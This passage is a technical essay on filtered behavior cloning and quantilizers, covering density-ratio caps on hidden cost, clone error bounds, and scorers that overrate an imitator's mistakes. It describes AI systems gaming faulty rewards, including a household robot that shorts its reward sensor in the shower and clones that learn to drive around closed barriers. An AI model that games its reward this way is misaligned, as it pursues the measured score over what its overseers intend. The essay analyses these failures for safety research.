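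Suppose couriers have to deliver a parcel by noon, and their route has a railway crossing. The crossing is open on half of the attempts, and the couriers then always arrive on time. When the crossing is closed, 99 percent of couriers wait and arrive late. The other 1 percent drive around the barrier and arrive on time.

| | Crossing open | Closed, courier waits | Closed, courier drives around |
|---|---|---|---|
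| Recorded attempts | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 |
| On time, so kept | 5,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Clone's next 10,000 attempts | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

The filter keeps 50.5 percent of attempts, so the cap on the kept data is 1.98. Driving around the barrier makes up 0.5 percent of all recordings and 0.99 percent of the kept ones, which is within the cap. But in every kept recording of a closed crossing, the courier drives around the barrier, so the clone learns to do the same. It drives around the barrier in half of all its attempts, 100 times as often as the couriers did. Its deliveries are all on time, so the measured score does not reveal the problem.

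This is the problem of unequal fractions across contexts, but here the contexts arise partway through the task. The filter keeps 1 percent of what couriers do at a closed crossing, so the density ratio there is 100. Ranking each attempt only against others with the same starting point doesn't help, because all the couriers start alike and luck affects them only later.

The effect can multiply when an attempt involves several pieces of bad luck. If there are three such crossings and couriers decide independently at each, the filter keeps 12.9 percent of attempts, which gives a cap of 7.8. Yet the clone drives around all three barriers in an eighth of its attempts, a million times as often as people do. Selecting whole attempts can therefore produce ratios as extreme as those from a strict filter on single actions, even though the fraction kept looks moderate.

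### When the ratios cancel

Let w(s) be the fraction of human attempts that pass the filter after reaching situation s, and let w(s, a) be the fraction that pass after the person takes action a there. The ideal clone multiplies the human probability of each action by w(s, a)/w(s). Over a whole trajectory, these factors multiply to

$$\frac{1}{w(s_1)}\;\times\;\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{w(s_t,a_t)}{w(s_{t+1})}\;\times\;w(s_T,a_T).$$

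The middle factors measure luck by comparing the chance of passing just after an action with the chance once the next situation is known. When a courier sets out, the chance of arriving on time is 0.505. If the crossing turns out to be closed, the chance falls to 0.01, so the factor is 0.505/0.01 = 50.5. Multiplying this by 1/0.505 gives the ratio of 100.

In a deterministic task, each action determines what happens next. The two chances are then equal and every middle factor is 1. The last factor is 1 for attempts that pass and 0 for the rest, so the product is $1/w(s_1)$ for attempts that pass. The bound of 1/p therefore holds again for the whole task, however many steps it has, provided the filter keeps the same fraction of attempts from every starting point. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use this cancellation in their proof about clones of the best attempts.

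Writing is deterministic in this sense, because when a model adds a word, the next situation is always the same text with that word at the end. A filter on whole answers to a given question therefore keeps its cap, however long the answers are. If the model can also search the web or run programs, chance again affects the outcome through the results it gets back.

The cancellation also requires the clone's input to include anything from earlier in the attempt that affects the score. Suppose people choose a fast or a slow road at random on each of two legs, and the filter keeps attempts with at least one fast leg. It keeps 75 percent of attempts, which gives a cap of 1.33. A clone whose input includes the first leg's choice stays within this cap, but a clone without that information takes the fast road two-thirds of the time on each leg. It therefore drives two fast legs in 44 percent of attempts,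 which is 1.78 times the human rate of 25 percent. It also drives two slow legs in 11 percent of attempts, even though the filter removed all such attempts from the human data.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the damage to the score when a task is almost deterministic. Suppose that each step goes differently from expected with probability at most ε, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that at least a fraction α of attempts from every starting point pass. The clone's average total is then below the filter's threshold by at most

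$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)T^2.$$

With one surprise per 1,000 steps and α = 0.1, the shortfall on a 20-step task is at most 4.8 of a possible 20 points. For tasks longer than 83 steps, this limit is higher than the highest possible total, so it provides no useful guarantee.

### Filters that favor gambles

Luck can also make the filter choose worse actions, even in a task with one step. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples in which one option pays reliably and another occasionally pays slightly more. Suppose half of a group of savers use an account that always pays 0.9, and the other half buy a ticket that has a 10 percent chance of paying 1 and otherwise pays nothing. The group earns 0.5 on average. If the filter keeps the top half of results, 90 percent of those come from the account, and the clone earns 0.82 on average. If it keeps only the top 5 percent, those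 are all winning tickets, so the clone always buys tickets and earns 0.1 on average.

Every cap holds here, since tickets become only twice as common. The strict filter selects for the chance of an extreme result, which is higher for the ticket. Goschin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refocuses on the best-scoring share of its candidates. When evaluations are noisy, the method optimizes a quantile of the results instead of their average. Their modified version, Proportional CE, optimizes the average and found better solutions in some of their noisy test problems.

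A milder filter doesn't always solve this. Suppose one way of repairing a machine works 90 percent of the time, but technicians use it in only 10 percent of cases. Their usual method works 10 percent of the time. Each method then accounts for half of the successful repairs, so a clone trained on the successes uses both equally and succeeds 50 percent of the time. That is much better than the technicians' 18 percent, but far below the better method's 90 percent. Selecting again from the same successes changes nothing, because they all have the same score.

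Judging actions by their average results ranks them correctly in both examples. The account has a value of 0.9 and the ticket 0.1, and the better repair ranks first whatever happened on a particular day. QFIL therefore avoids selecting for luck, as long as its value estimates are accurate.

The closed crossing is a harder case. Driving around the barrier reliably gets the parcel there on time, so its high value isn't due to luck. A filter on single actions protects against it only by keeping a fixed fraction of the behavior in that situation. With p = 0.5 and ties broken at random, the clone drives around 2 percent of closed barriers instead of all of them.

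This result depends heavily on how ties are handled. At the closed crossing, 99 percent of behavior has the same value, and the cutoff falls exactly on that value. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' rule keeps only actions strictly above the cutoff in some places, and also keeps those at the cutoff in others. The strict version keeps only the reckless action, which again gives a ratio of 100, while the other version keeps everything. Their proof assumes that such ties don't occur.

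### Limiting time in each situation

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control takes another approach to long tasks. It limits how often a policy visits each situation compared with people, instead of limiting the ratio for every trajectory. As with the ordinary cost bound, people's average hidden cost is at most k, and an opponent does best to put all of it on the situation whose visits the policy has increased by the largest factor. The designer therefore chooses a policy π to maximize

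$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)\,R(s)\;-\;k\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_D(s)},$$

where R(s) is the measured reward in situation s, and $Z_\pi(s)$ and $Z_D(s)$ are the shares of time that the policy and people spend there. Later steps can count less in these shares.

In the courier example, people drive around the barrier in 0.5 percent of attempts. Under a cap of 10 on visits, a policy could do so in at most 5 percent of attempts, and 55 percent of its deliveries would arrive on time. The limit doesn't grow with the number of steps, because the total harm is a sum over situations and each term grows at most tenfold.

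This relies on the independence assumption that the harm in a situation depends only on the situation, not on how the system got there. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the description of a situation includes. If it includes how many losses the accountant has postponed in a row, the twentieth postponement is a situation people almost never reach, and a cap of 10 allows it in at most about ten attempts in a million. If the description leaves out the count, each postponement looks like an ordinary week, so the policy can postpone every loss at a ratio of 2.

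The best policy generally has to choose at random, like a quantilizer, but it can no longer be described simply as a top fraction. This is because a policy has to pass through some situations to reach others, so it can't distribute its time freely. Kosoy shows that linear programming can find the best guaranteed value in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A follow-up, *computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows the same for the policy itself.

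These calculations need a finite list of situations, the probability of moving between them, and the rate at which people visit each one. Filtered imitation is popular partly because it needs none of this. But designers could still use the central idea to test the clone before deployment, by running it in a simulator and comparing how often it enters each kind of situation with how often people did. For the couriers, a few dozen trial runs would be enough to show that the clone drives around barriers in half of its attempts.

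### Many plans that rely on one error

Choosing at random among many high-scoring plans may give little protection if they all depend on the same faulty score. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies systems whose observed reward is wrong in some situations. In its example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The robot may have thousands of ways to reach the shower, and if nothing else scores as high, choosing at random among the highest-scoring plans only changes which route it takes there.

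They propose sampling among the places where the reward comes from. In the simplest version, the robot can remain anywhere it likes. It explores every situation, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random, and stays there. If m of the n situations on the list have false rewards and are really worth nothing, the robot's average true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right).$$

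With a threshold of 0.8 and one false reward among 20, this is 0.76. Everitt and colleagues also assume that high rewards are common, with at least half of all situations worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth worth 0.9 or more, and so on. If at most 0.1 percent of situations have false rewards, the robot then comes within about 0.06 of the maximum reward of 1.

In most tasks, a system can't collect reward by standing still. The general version therefore gives each candidate policy its own non-overlapping set of situations and requires every situation in a set to supply a fair share of that policy's reward. It picks a situation at random from all the sets and follows the policy whose set contains it. A policy with many sources of reward is more likely to be selected, and one false reward can do less damage to it. The same formula holds, but δ may have to be close to zero if the system spends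 most of its time traveling between rewards. Everitt and colleagues say this version is unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every policy that picks its actions from the current situation alone.

They tested the simple idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, between one and four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. The table gives average true rewards over 100 runs. The last column gives the expected true reward from choosing at random between the goal tiles and the false tile.

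| Goal tiles | Q-learning (a standard method) | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the false tile. The quantilizers did far better with two or four goal tiles, and about as well as the theory predicts. In the first row, all three thresholds leave the same two tiles to choose from, so the three results should be equal, but they differ by too much to be chance. The program probably didn't follow the definition exactly.

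These agents sample evenly from situations, whereas filtered imitation samples from human behavior. Their protection depends on false rewards being rare among all high-reward situations, including those people never visit. But the demonstrations that pass a filter can also lack variety in the source of their high scores. For example, a thousand deliveries may take different routes but all be recorded as on time because they end at the same depot, whose clock runs slow. Designers should therefore check where the high scores come from as well as how much the routes vary.

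## How many demonstrations a small top fraction needs

A filter that keeps the top fraction p of N demonstrations leaves pN to learn from. With N = 10,000, the top 10 percent is 1,000 demonstrations and the top 1 percent is 100. To get 1,000 demonstrations from the top 1 percent, designers would have to record 100,000. If scores are normally distributed, the mean score is 1.755 standard deviations above the human average for the top 10 percent and 2.67 for the top 1 percent. Designers would therefore record ten times as many demonstrations to increase the margin above the human average by about half.

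If designers can't record more, a stricter filter means a smaller training set. A clone of 100 demonstrations will usually copy them less accurately than a clone of 1,000, and its mistakes lower its score. Suppose the mistakes cost 200/(pN) standard deviations, so that a clone of 1,000 demonstrations loses 0.2 and a clone of 100 loses 2. (The 200 is an invented constant. The real figure depends on the task and the model, and designers would have to measure it.)

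| Fraction kept | Mean score of what is kept | Clone's score, N = 10,000 | Clone's score, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 1.55 | 1.73 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 1.66 | 2.02 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.67 | 2.47 |
| 0.5% | 2.89 | −1.11 | 2.49 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | −16.63 | 1.37 |

The best fraction to keep is about 5 percent of 10,000 recordings and about 0.6 percent of 100,000. These filters keep roughly 480 and 620 demonstrations, so nearly all of the extra recordings go into stricter selection rather than a larger training set. The exact fraction matters little near the best value. With 10,000 recordings, any fraction between 3 and 8 percent scores within 0.07 of the best.

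The learning cost has the same form as the limit on hidden cost, k/p, with 200/N in place of k. Designers who care about both can add them and find the best p as before. If people's average hidden cost is 0.05, the best fraction is about 14 percent with 10,000 recordings, 11 percent with 100,000 and 10.5 percent with an unlimited number. Beyond about 4,000 recordings, the hidden cost term is larger than the learning term, and adding more recordings soon does little to lower the best fraction.

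### How a clone's error shrinks with data

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, derive the bound that current work on behavior cloning starts from. Let Π be the set of policies the model could learn, R the largest possible total score, and δ the chance that the bound fails. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, then substituting pN for the number of demonstrations shows that the clone's average score falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

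$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{pN}.$$

The length of the task doesn't appear in this formula. Older analyses counted the clone's errors step by step and multiplied by the number of steps, while Foster and colleagues treat cloning as estimating the probability of whole trajectories. Longer tasks can still need more data if they require a more complicated policy, which makes Π larger. In one of Foster and colleagues' experiments, models learned to close brackets in the right order, and the models' errors increased with sequence length.

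The bound can be very loose. Suppose a clerk handles 50 equally common kinds of complaint and always answers each kind with the same one of four standard replies. There are 4⁵⁰ possible policies, so with δ = 0.05 the bound is 584R/(pN). For 100 demonstrations this is almost six times the highest possible score, so it guarantees nothing. But 100 demonstrations would on average cover about 87 percent of the complaints, and a lookup table would answer all of those correctly.

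A quantilizer usually has to choose at random, and random behavior is harder to copy. The bound for random demonstrators is, up to constant factors,

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{pN}} \;+\; R\,\log(pN)\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{pN},$$

where σ measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the score. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the square root in general, even with only two candidate policies and a demonstrator who answers questions during training. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees*, as its title begins, gives the same rates in terms of the number of demonstrations: *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that it grows as 1/ε for a deterministic demonstrator and 1/ε² for a random one, where ε is the shortfall. At a fixed p, halving the shortfall can therefore take four times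 as many recordings.

Filtering also reduces σ, because the kept actions have similar scores. For a one-step task with roughly normal scores, σ falls from 1 to 0.41 at p = 10 percent and to 0.31 at p = 1 percent. At p = 10 percent, the first term is therefore only 1.3 times as large as it is for a clone of all the data, and at p = 1 percent it is 3.1 times as large. The second term grows almost in proportion to 1/p, and it dominates when few demonstrations are left.

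The best p depends heavily on which term dominates. If the loss in the earlier example were inversely proportional to the square root of pN, and a clone trained on 1,000 demonstrations still lost 0.2, then a clone trained on 100 would lose 0.63 instead of 2. The best fraction for 10,000 recordings would be about 0.9 percent instead of 5 percent. Designers therefore need to measure how error changes with training set size, which they can do by training clones on random subsets of different sizes.

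### When the bound doesn't apply

These bounds assume that the demonstrations come from running the policy that the clone should copy. The assumption holds for single actions filtered within each context and for whole attempts at a deterministic task from a fixed starting point. It fails for the couriers at the railway crossing, because the crossing is open more often in the kept recordings than any policy could make it.

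*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that the guarantee gives no useful bound for a deterministic demonstrator whose actions vary continuously. Many robot models avoid continuous actions by rounding each movement to one of a fixed list. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that cloning then achieves the best possible rate if the system is stable and the policy is smooth, but the rounding adds an error that more demonstrations can't remove.

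Occasional slips by the demonstrator can be far more expensive. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a good policy whose actions a noise process replaces with probability η at each step. They prove that matching the good policy from recordings alone takes a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the task, in proportion to

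$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\eta}\right)^{H+2}$$

for a task of H steps. Filtering faces similar arithmetic. If people slip on 5 percent of steps, only 0.6 percent of 100-step attempts contain no slip, so a filter that keeps only flawless attempts needs about 169 recordings for each one it keeps. It also raises the limit on hidden cost to 169 times the human average. Sriraman and colleagues show that the exponential growth disappears if the learner can act for itself and ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations it reaches, though this requires people to be available during training.

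### Checking for rare harms

A small training set also gives designers little evidence about harm. If reviewers inspect all 100 demonstrations that passed a filter and find nothing harmful, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate of harmful behavior in the filtered distribution is below about 3 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, 37 percent of such samples would still contain no harmful demonstrations.

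Also inspecting the discarded recordings doesn't improve this limit. If 10,000 recordings contain no harmful case, the human rate of harmful cases is below about 0.03 percent, and a filter at p = 1 percent can raise it a hundredfold, to 3 percent. In general, inspecting all the data gives a limit of 3/N on the human rate, and dividing by p gives 3/(pN), the same limit as inspecting only the recordings the filter kept.

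If accident records show that people cause some harm once in a million actions, the same filter can raise the rate to at most one in 10,000. Reviewers who inspected only the kept demonstrations would need 30,000 harmless ones to show this, which would take three million recordings. A team could instead run the trained clone 30,000 times in a simulator, if the simulator can reproduce the harm and someone recognizes it.

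### Quantity against quality

Early experiments on this tradeoff used recordings of programs instead of people. In *Curriculum Offline Imitating Learning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained clones on the top 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of all the attempts a program made while learning to control a simulated walking robot. None of the clones became better than mediocre, because strict filters left too little data and mild ones left too many bad attempts. They call this the quantity-quality dilemma.

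*Decision Transformer*, from the same year, found that the best fraction varied widely between tasks. The table gives its clones' average scores for each fraction of time steps kept. A score of 100 matches an expert on the robot tasks and a professional player on the Atari games.

| Training data | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, one mediocre program (4 tasks) | 59.7 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
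| Robots, a program's learning history (4 tasks) | 53.7 | 45.9 | 37.5 | 18.6 |
| Atari, Breakout | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Atari, Pong | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Atari, Qbert | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Atari, Seaquest | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Filtering made little difference when a single program had produced all the data, because its attempts were similar in quality. Filtering nearly tripled the score on the learning histories, which mixed early failures with later successes. Keeping only the top tenth gave the worst results on the Atari games.

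*Decision Transformer* attributes the Atari results to scarce data, but whether data is scarce depends on how hard the task is. The Atari datasets had 500,000 time steps, more than the 25,000 to 400,000 in the learning histories for the walking and hopping robots. However, the Atari models had to learn from images, while the robot models took as input a short list of numbers, such as joint angles. In terms of the theory, the Atari models had a much larger Π.

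Later work supports strict filtering on the easier tasks. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared a small clone trained on the top 10 percent of attempts with a Decision Transformer, the larger model that takes the desired score as an input. With the reward given only at the end of each attempt, the clone scored higher on seven of nine robot datasets and averaged 78.2, against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer and 38.7 for a clone trained on all the data. On a cube-lifting task, training on only the 244 successes among 1,500 attempts raised the success rate from 46 to 94 percent. When the Decision Transformer was trained on the same top 10 percent, its average on the nine datasets fell to 72.9, so it had apparently been learning from the attempts that the filter removed.

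None of these comparisons separates the benefit of better data from the harm from having less of it. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does so by comparing the best-scored half of 5,000 human demonstrations on a simulated robot arm with a random half of the same size. The models it tests turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. After further training on the test tasks, X-VLA succeeded 5.75 percentage points more often if it had learned from the best-scored demonstrations. For a smaller model, SmolVLA, the difference was 1.08 points, which could be chance with 1,200 trials per model. The choice of score also mattered. When Yan and colleagues selected short stretches of movement using a different measure of progress, the best-scored half was 3 points worse than a random half for X-VLA and about 3 points better for SmolVLA.

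### Training on everything, then on the best

A clone can learn much of what it needs from good and bad demonstrations alike, such as how to recognize a cup or keep an arm steady. Designers can therefore train a model on all N demonstrations and then fine-tune it on only the best pN.

Liu and colleagues tested how much a good starting point helps. They trained a program to control a simulated hopping robot and saved copies at several stages. An untrained network needed many demonstrations to imitate the finished program, while a copy from two-thirds of the way through training did well with every number of demonstrations they tried. But that copy already behaved much like the finished program, and a clone of ordinary human behavior may start much further from the top 1 percent.

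In terms of the theory, the first round of training leaves fewer policies to choose between in the second. If it left only 1,000 plausible policies for the clerk, instead of 4⁵⁰, the same guarantee would need about a seventh as many demonstrations. This works only if the filtered behavior is among the 1,000.

With enough good data and training, fine-tuning approaches the same target as ordinary filtered imitation. If training stops early, the model ends up somewhere between the human distribution and that target. As a rough illustration, a policy that follows the quantilizer 70 percent of the time and imitates ordinary human behavior otherwise has a cap of about 70 at p = 1 percent, instead of 100, and a lower score. A fine-tuned model also has an advantage in situations where no demonstration passed the filter, because its earlier training included what people do there.

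Liu and colleagues' own method moves toward the best behavior in stages. At each stage, the model learns from the attempts it could already nearly reproduce and removes them from the pool, while a rising threshold discards poor attempts. On the walking task, the method reached the best performance in the data. But it ultimately targets the best policy in the collection, so designers don't choose the effective p, which depends on how much of the data that policy produced.

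### Using the score as an input

Conditioning a model on the score also avoids discarding data, and the score can be a simple label such as "good" or "bad". *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* uses a label that marks whether an action was better than expected. Physical Intelligence, the robotics company that developed it, objected that exponential weights discard or nearly discard much of the data. *ALIGN* (2026) describes another system, χ₀, that also turns a predicted advantage into a two-valued label, and proposes predicting the label directly.

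As with filtering, the target is the quantilizer if the good label means "in the top fraction p for this situation". But only pN demonstrations have that label, so the quantilizer is still difficult to learn when p is very small.

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* also gives a formula for strengthening the label's effect. If D(a | good) is the probability that the model gives action a under the good label, the new policy is proportional to

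$$D(a)\left(\frac{D(a \mid \text{good})}{D(a)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

With β = 1, this is ordinary conditioning. If every action is either always good or always bad, a larger β changes nothing, because the bracket is 1/p for all good actions and zero for the rest. With noisy scores, a larger β can push the policy past the cap. Suppose people take a reckless shortcut 1 percent of the time and it always earns the good label, while everything else earns it one time in eleven. The good label then covers 10 percent of behavior. At β = 1, the policy takes the shortcut 10 percent of the time, which is ten times the human rate and exactly at the cap. At β = 2 it does so 55 percent of the time, and at β = 3, 93 percent.

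Yan and colleagues compared labeling their human demonstrations by quality with filtering them. They divided episodes into five equal groups by quality and added the group number to the written instruction, so requesting the top group corresponds to p = 20 percent before any fine-tuning. Compared with plain cloning, the labels raised success by about 0.6 percentage points for π₀.₅, 3.7 for SmolVLA and 2.1 for X-VLA. SmolVLA did better on average with labels than with filtering, but X-VLA did better with filtering in all four matched comparisons. SmolVLA was the only one of the three whose movement network started from random weights, which may explain why it benefited most from keeping all the data.

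## Whether the guarantee survives an imperfect imitator

Whether designers filter their demonstrations or label them, they deploy a trained model. Q̂ denotes this model's behavior, and Q denotes the ideal quantilizer. The proof of the cost bound requires every action to be at most 1/p times as likely as it is among people. A trained model easily violates this condition because neural networks usually give every possible action some probability, including actions that no person has ever taken, for which the density ratio is infinite.

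A weaker bound survives. Let ε be the total variation distance between Q̂ and Q (the largest gap in any event's probability), and let M be the largest possible hidden cost. The clone can be more costly than the quantilizer only because it takes some actions too often. The excess probability of those actions adds up to ε, and each of them costs at most M, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat Q}[c] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q[c] + \varepsilon M \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{p} + \varepsilon M.$$

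Suppose people cause some harm once in a million actions. With p = 0.1, the ideal quantilizer causes it at most once in 100,000 actions. If the clone has an error of 1 percent, the ceiling rises to 0.00001 + 0.01, or about 1 percent, which is about a thousand times the ideal quantilizer's ceiling. Almost all of this comes from the clone's error, so the ceiling would hardly fall if the harm were rarer among people or the filter were milder. If M has no limit, there is no bound.

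A clone can reach this ceiling by following the quantilizer 99 percent of the time and taking the harmful action the other 1 percent. Real clones probably spread their errors over many actions, most of them harmless, but a 1 percent error is hard to detect. Even the best possible judge, guessing whether an action came from the clone or from the kept recordings, would be right only 50.5 percent of the time, and it would take about 40,000 guesses to distinguish that from chance.

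The bound also applies to long tasks if Q and Q̂ are distributions over whole trajectories and M is the largest total cost. Cao and Xie use the same inequality for measured rewards. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, a clone's total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the number of steps times the total variation distance.

### What training with log loss controls

Behavior cloning doesn't directly limit the total variation distance. Foster and colleagues work with the squared Hellinger distance,

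$$D_H^2(\hat Q, Q) = \sum_a \left(\sqrt{\hat Q(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2,$$

which runs from 0 to 2. If the set of policies Π contains Q, a clone that minimizes the log loss on pN kept demonstrations has, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D_H^2(\hat Q, Q) \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{pN}.$$

No such guarantee holds for the KL divergence. Suppose the quantilizer takes a certain action once in 10,000 times, and none of the 1,000 kept recordings shows it. A model that fits the recordings exactly gives that action a probability of zero, so KL(Q‖Q̂) is infinite, while the squared Hellinger distance is only about 0.0001. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *The Coverage Principle* with a biased coin that never lands heads in the training data.

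To turn the Hellinger distance into a limit on cost, *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) supplies the inequality

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\hat Q}[c]} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q[c]} + \sqrt{M}\,D_H(\hat Q, Q).$$

This is the triangle inequality for vectors. The left side is the length of the vector with entries √(Q̂(a)c(a)), and the first term on the right is the length of the same vector for Q. The difference between the two vectors has length at most √M times the Hellinger distance. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a looser form without square roots, in which the clone's cost is at most three times the quantilizer's cost, plus 4M times the squared Hellinger distance.

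With a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 in the earlier example, the first inequality gives a ceiling of 1.06 percent and the looser one gives 4 percent. The simple bound would give 10 percent, because that distance allows a total variation distance of up to 10 percent. The simple bound is worse because it treats all errors alike. If a clone takes a common action 63 percent of the time instead of 60 percent, that adds 0.0004 to the squared Hellinger distance. If it gives the same 3 percentage points to an action that the quantilizer never takes, that adds 0.03, about 80 times as much. Limiting the squared Hellinger distance therefore limits how often the clone takes actions the quantilizer never would much more tightly than it limits errors in the frequency of common actions.

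Even so, certifying a rare harm takes a lot of data. Suppose Π contains 4⁵⁰ policies, as in the example of the clerk with 50 kinds of complaint, and δ is 0.05. To show that the clone causes the harm at most 2 times in 100,000, which is twice the ideal ceiling, designers would need about 84 million kept demonstrations. With 1,000, they could show only that the rate is at most 15 percent.

Designers can learn little about this error from the loss. If 1 percent of a clone's actions are ones no person takes, and the clone is otherwise perfect, its loss is only 0.01 nats above the minimum. Designers don't know the minimum, because it depends on how varied the demonstrators' behavior is. A loss of 0.70 nats could come from a perfect model or from a flawed model of slightly more predictable people. Chen and colleagues point out that, for this reason, nobody can generally estimate a model's divergence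 from the data distribution.

### Filtering before or after learning

Designers who filter first train on only pN demonstrations. If they clone everyone first and select from the clone's output at run time, they can train on all N, but the selection can multiply the clone's errors. Write ε(n) for the total variation error of a clone trained on n demonstrations. The two orders then have these ceilings:

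$$\text{filter first: } \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{p} + \varepsilon(pN)\,M, \qquad \text{select at run time: } \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c] + \varepsilon(N)\,M}{p}.$$

The second follows from applying the cost bound to a quantilizer whose base distribution is the clone. So the comparison is between ε(pN) and ε(N)/p. If the error is proportional to 1/nʳ, then ε(pN) = ε(N)/pʳ, and filtering first has the lower ceiling whenever r < 1. The table assumes that a clone of all the data has an error of 1 percent.

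| How the error shrinks | Filter first, p = 10% | Run time, p = 10% | Filter first, p = 1% | Run time, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (the model is too simple) | 1% | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| As 1/√n | 3.2% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| As 1/n | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Cloning a quantilizer usually follows the square-root rate, because its actions are random, so this comparison favors filtering first.

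For rare harms, though, the advantage disappears. Putting Foster and colleagues' guarantee into the Hellinger inequality gives the same ceiling for both orders:

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[c]} + \sqrt{\frac{2M\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}\right)^2.$$

The square-root rate describes how slowly a clone learns the exact frequencies of common actions. The probability it wrongly gives to actions that people almost never take shrinks roughly as 1/n, even when the demonstrators act at random. (The tie assumes that filtered behavior is as easy to model as ordinary behavior. A sharp cutoff may make it harder.)

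Two designs with the same ceiling can carry different risks. In the first design, the factor of 1/p comes from having less data, regardless of the scorer. In the second, it appears only if the scorer ranks the clone's mistakes above its accurate imitations. If the scores are unrelated to whether the clone erred, a 1 percent error rate stays at 1 percent after selection. A good scorer can remove mistakes, for example by rejecting every attempt in which a robot drops the cup.

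Chen and colleagues find a similar multiplication for a different kind of error. They study best-of-N sampling with a scorer that is always right, and measure a model's coverage error at N, the share of real responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability. If 10 percent of real responses solve a task, the failure rate of selection can be ten times the coverage error at N/10. In their experiment on finding paths through graphs, the model's divergence from the data fell steadily during training, but its coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than divergence did. Designers who select at run time therefore can't assume that the model with the lowest loss is the best one to select from.

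Coverage error measures only what a model leaves out. A model that produced nonsense half the time and real responses otherwise would have no coverage error at any N above 2. With a perfect scorer, the nonsense would only waste some draws, but a scorer that approximates what people want may give the nonsense the highest score.

### Why a scorer may favor the imitator's mistakes

Designers usually build and test scorers on human behavior, so scorers are least reliable on actions no person takes. Their errors there can be large in either direction, and selection keeps only those that are too high. Suppose the scores of accurately imitated actions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that 1 percent of the clone's actions are mistakes, and that their scores have the same mean but a standard deviation of 3.

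| Fraction kept | Share of all mistakes that pass | Share of kept actions that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1% |
| 10% | 33% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 21% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 96% |

Mistakes do not score higher than ordinary actions on average, and the filter removes most of them. But at the strictest setting, almost all the actions that remain are mistakes, because very few ordinary actions score high enough to pass.

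A filter on recordings avoids this and can also use better information. The profit on a recorded trade is already known, while a scorer at run time has to predict a trade's profit before the system acts. For example, a clone might propose an order for a negative number of shares. The exchange would reject it, but a profit model trained without such orders might rate it very highly.

Another remedy is to use a pessimistic scorer, one that rates answers cautiously. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes such a scorer, then trains language models by reinforcement learning to score well on it. Models trained with an ordinary scorer did much better with a KL penalty, but those trained with the pessimistic scorer did better without one, although they moved far from the original model. This may well help against overrated answers, but it no longer keeps the model close to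 human behavior, so it doesn't limit harms that neither scorer measures.

### Staying close to an imitator of people

Cohen and colleagues ask what happens when a reinforcement learning agent under a KL limit can search for an imitator's errors. Developers hope that an agent kept close to a model of human behavior will also stay close to how people actually behave.

This inference fails for KL divergence, which doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a person never takes some action, and a clone takes it 0.5 percent of the time. The person's divergence from the clone is only 0.005 nats, so the clone is an excellent imitator. An agent that behaves exactly like the clone has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

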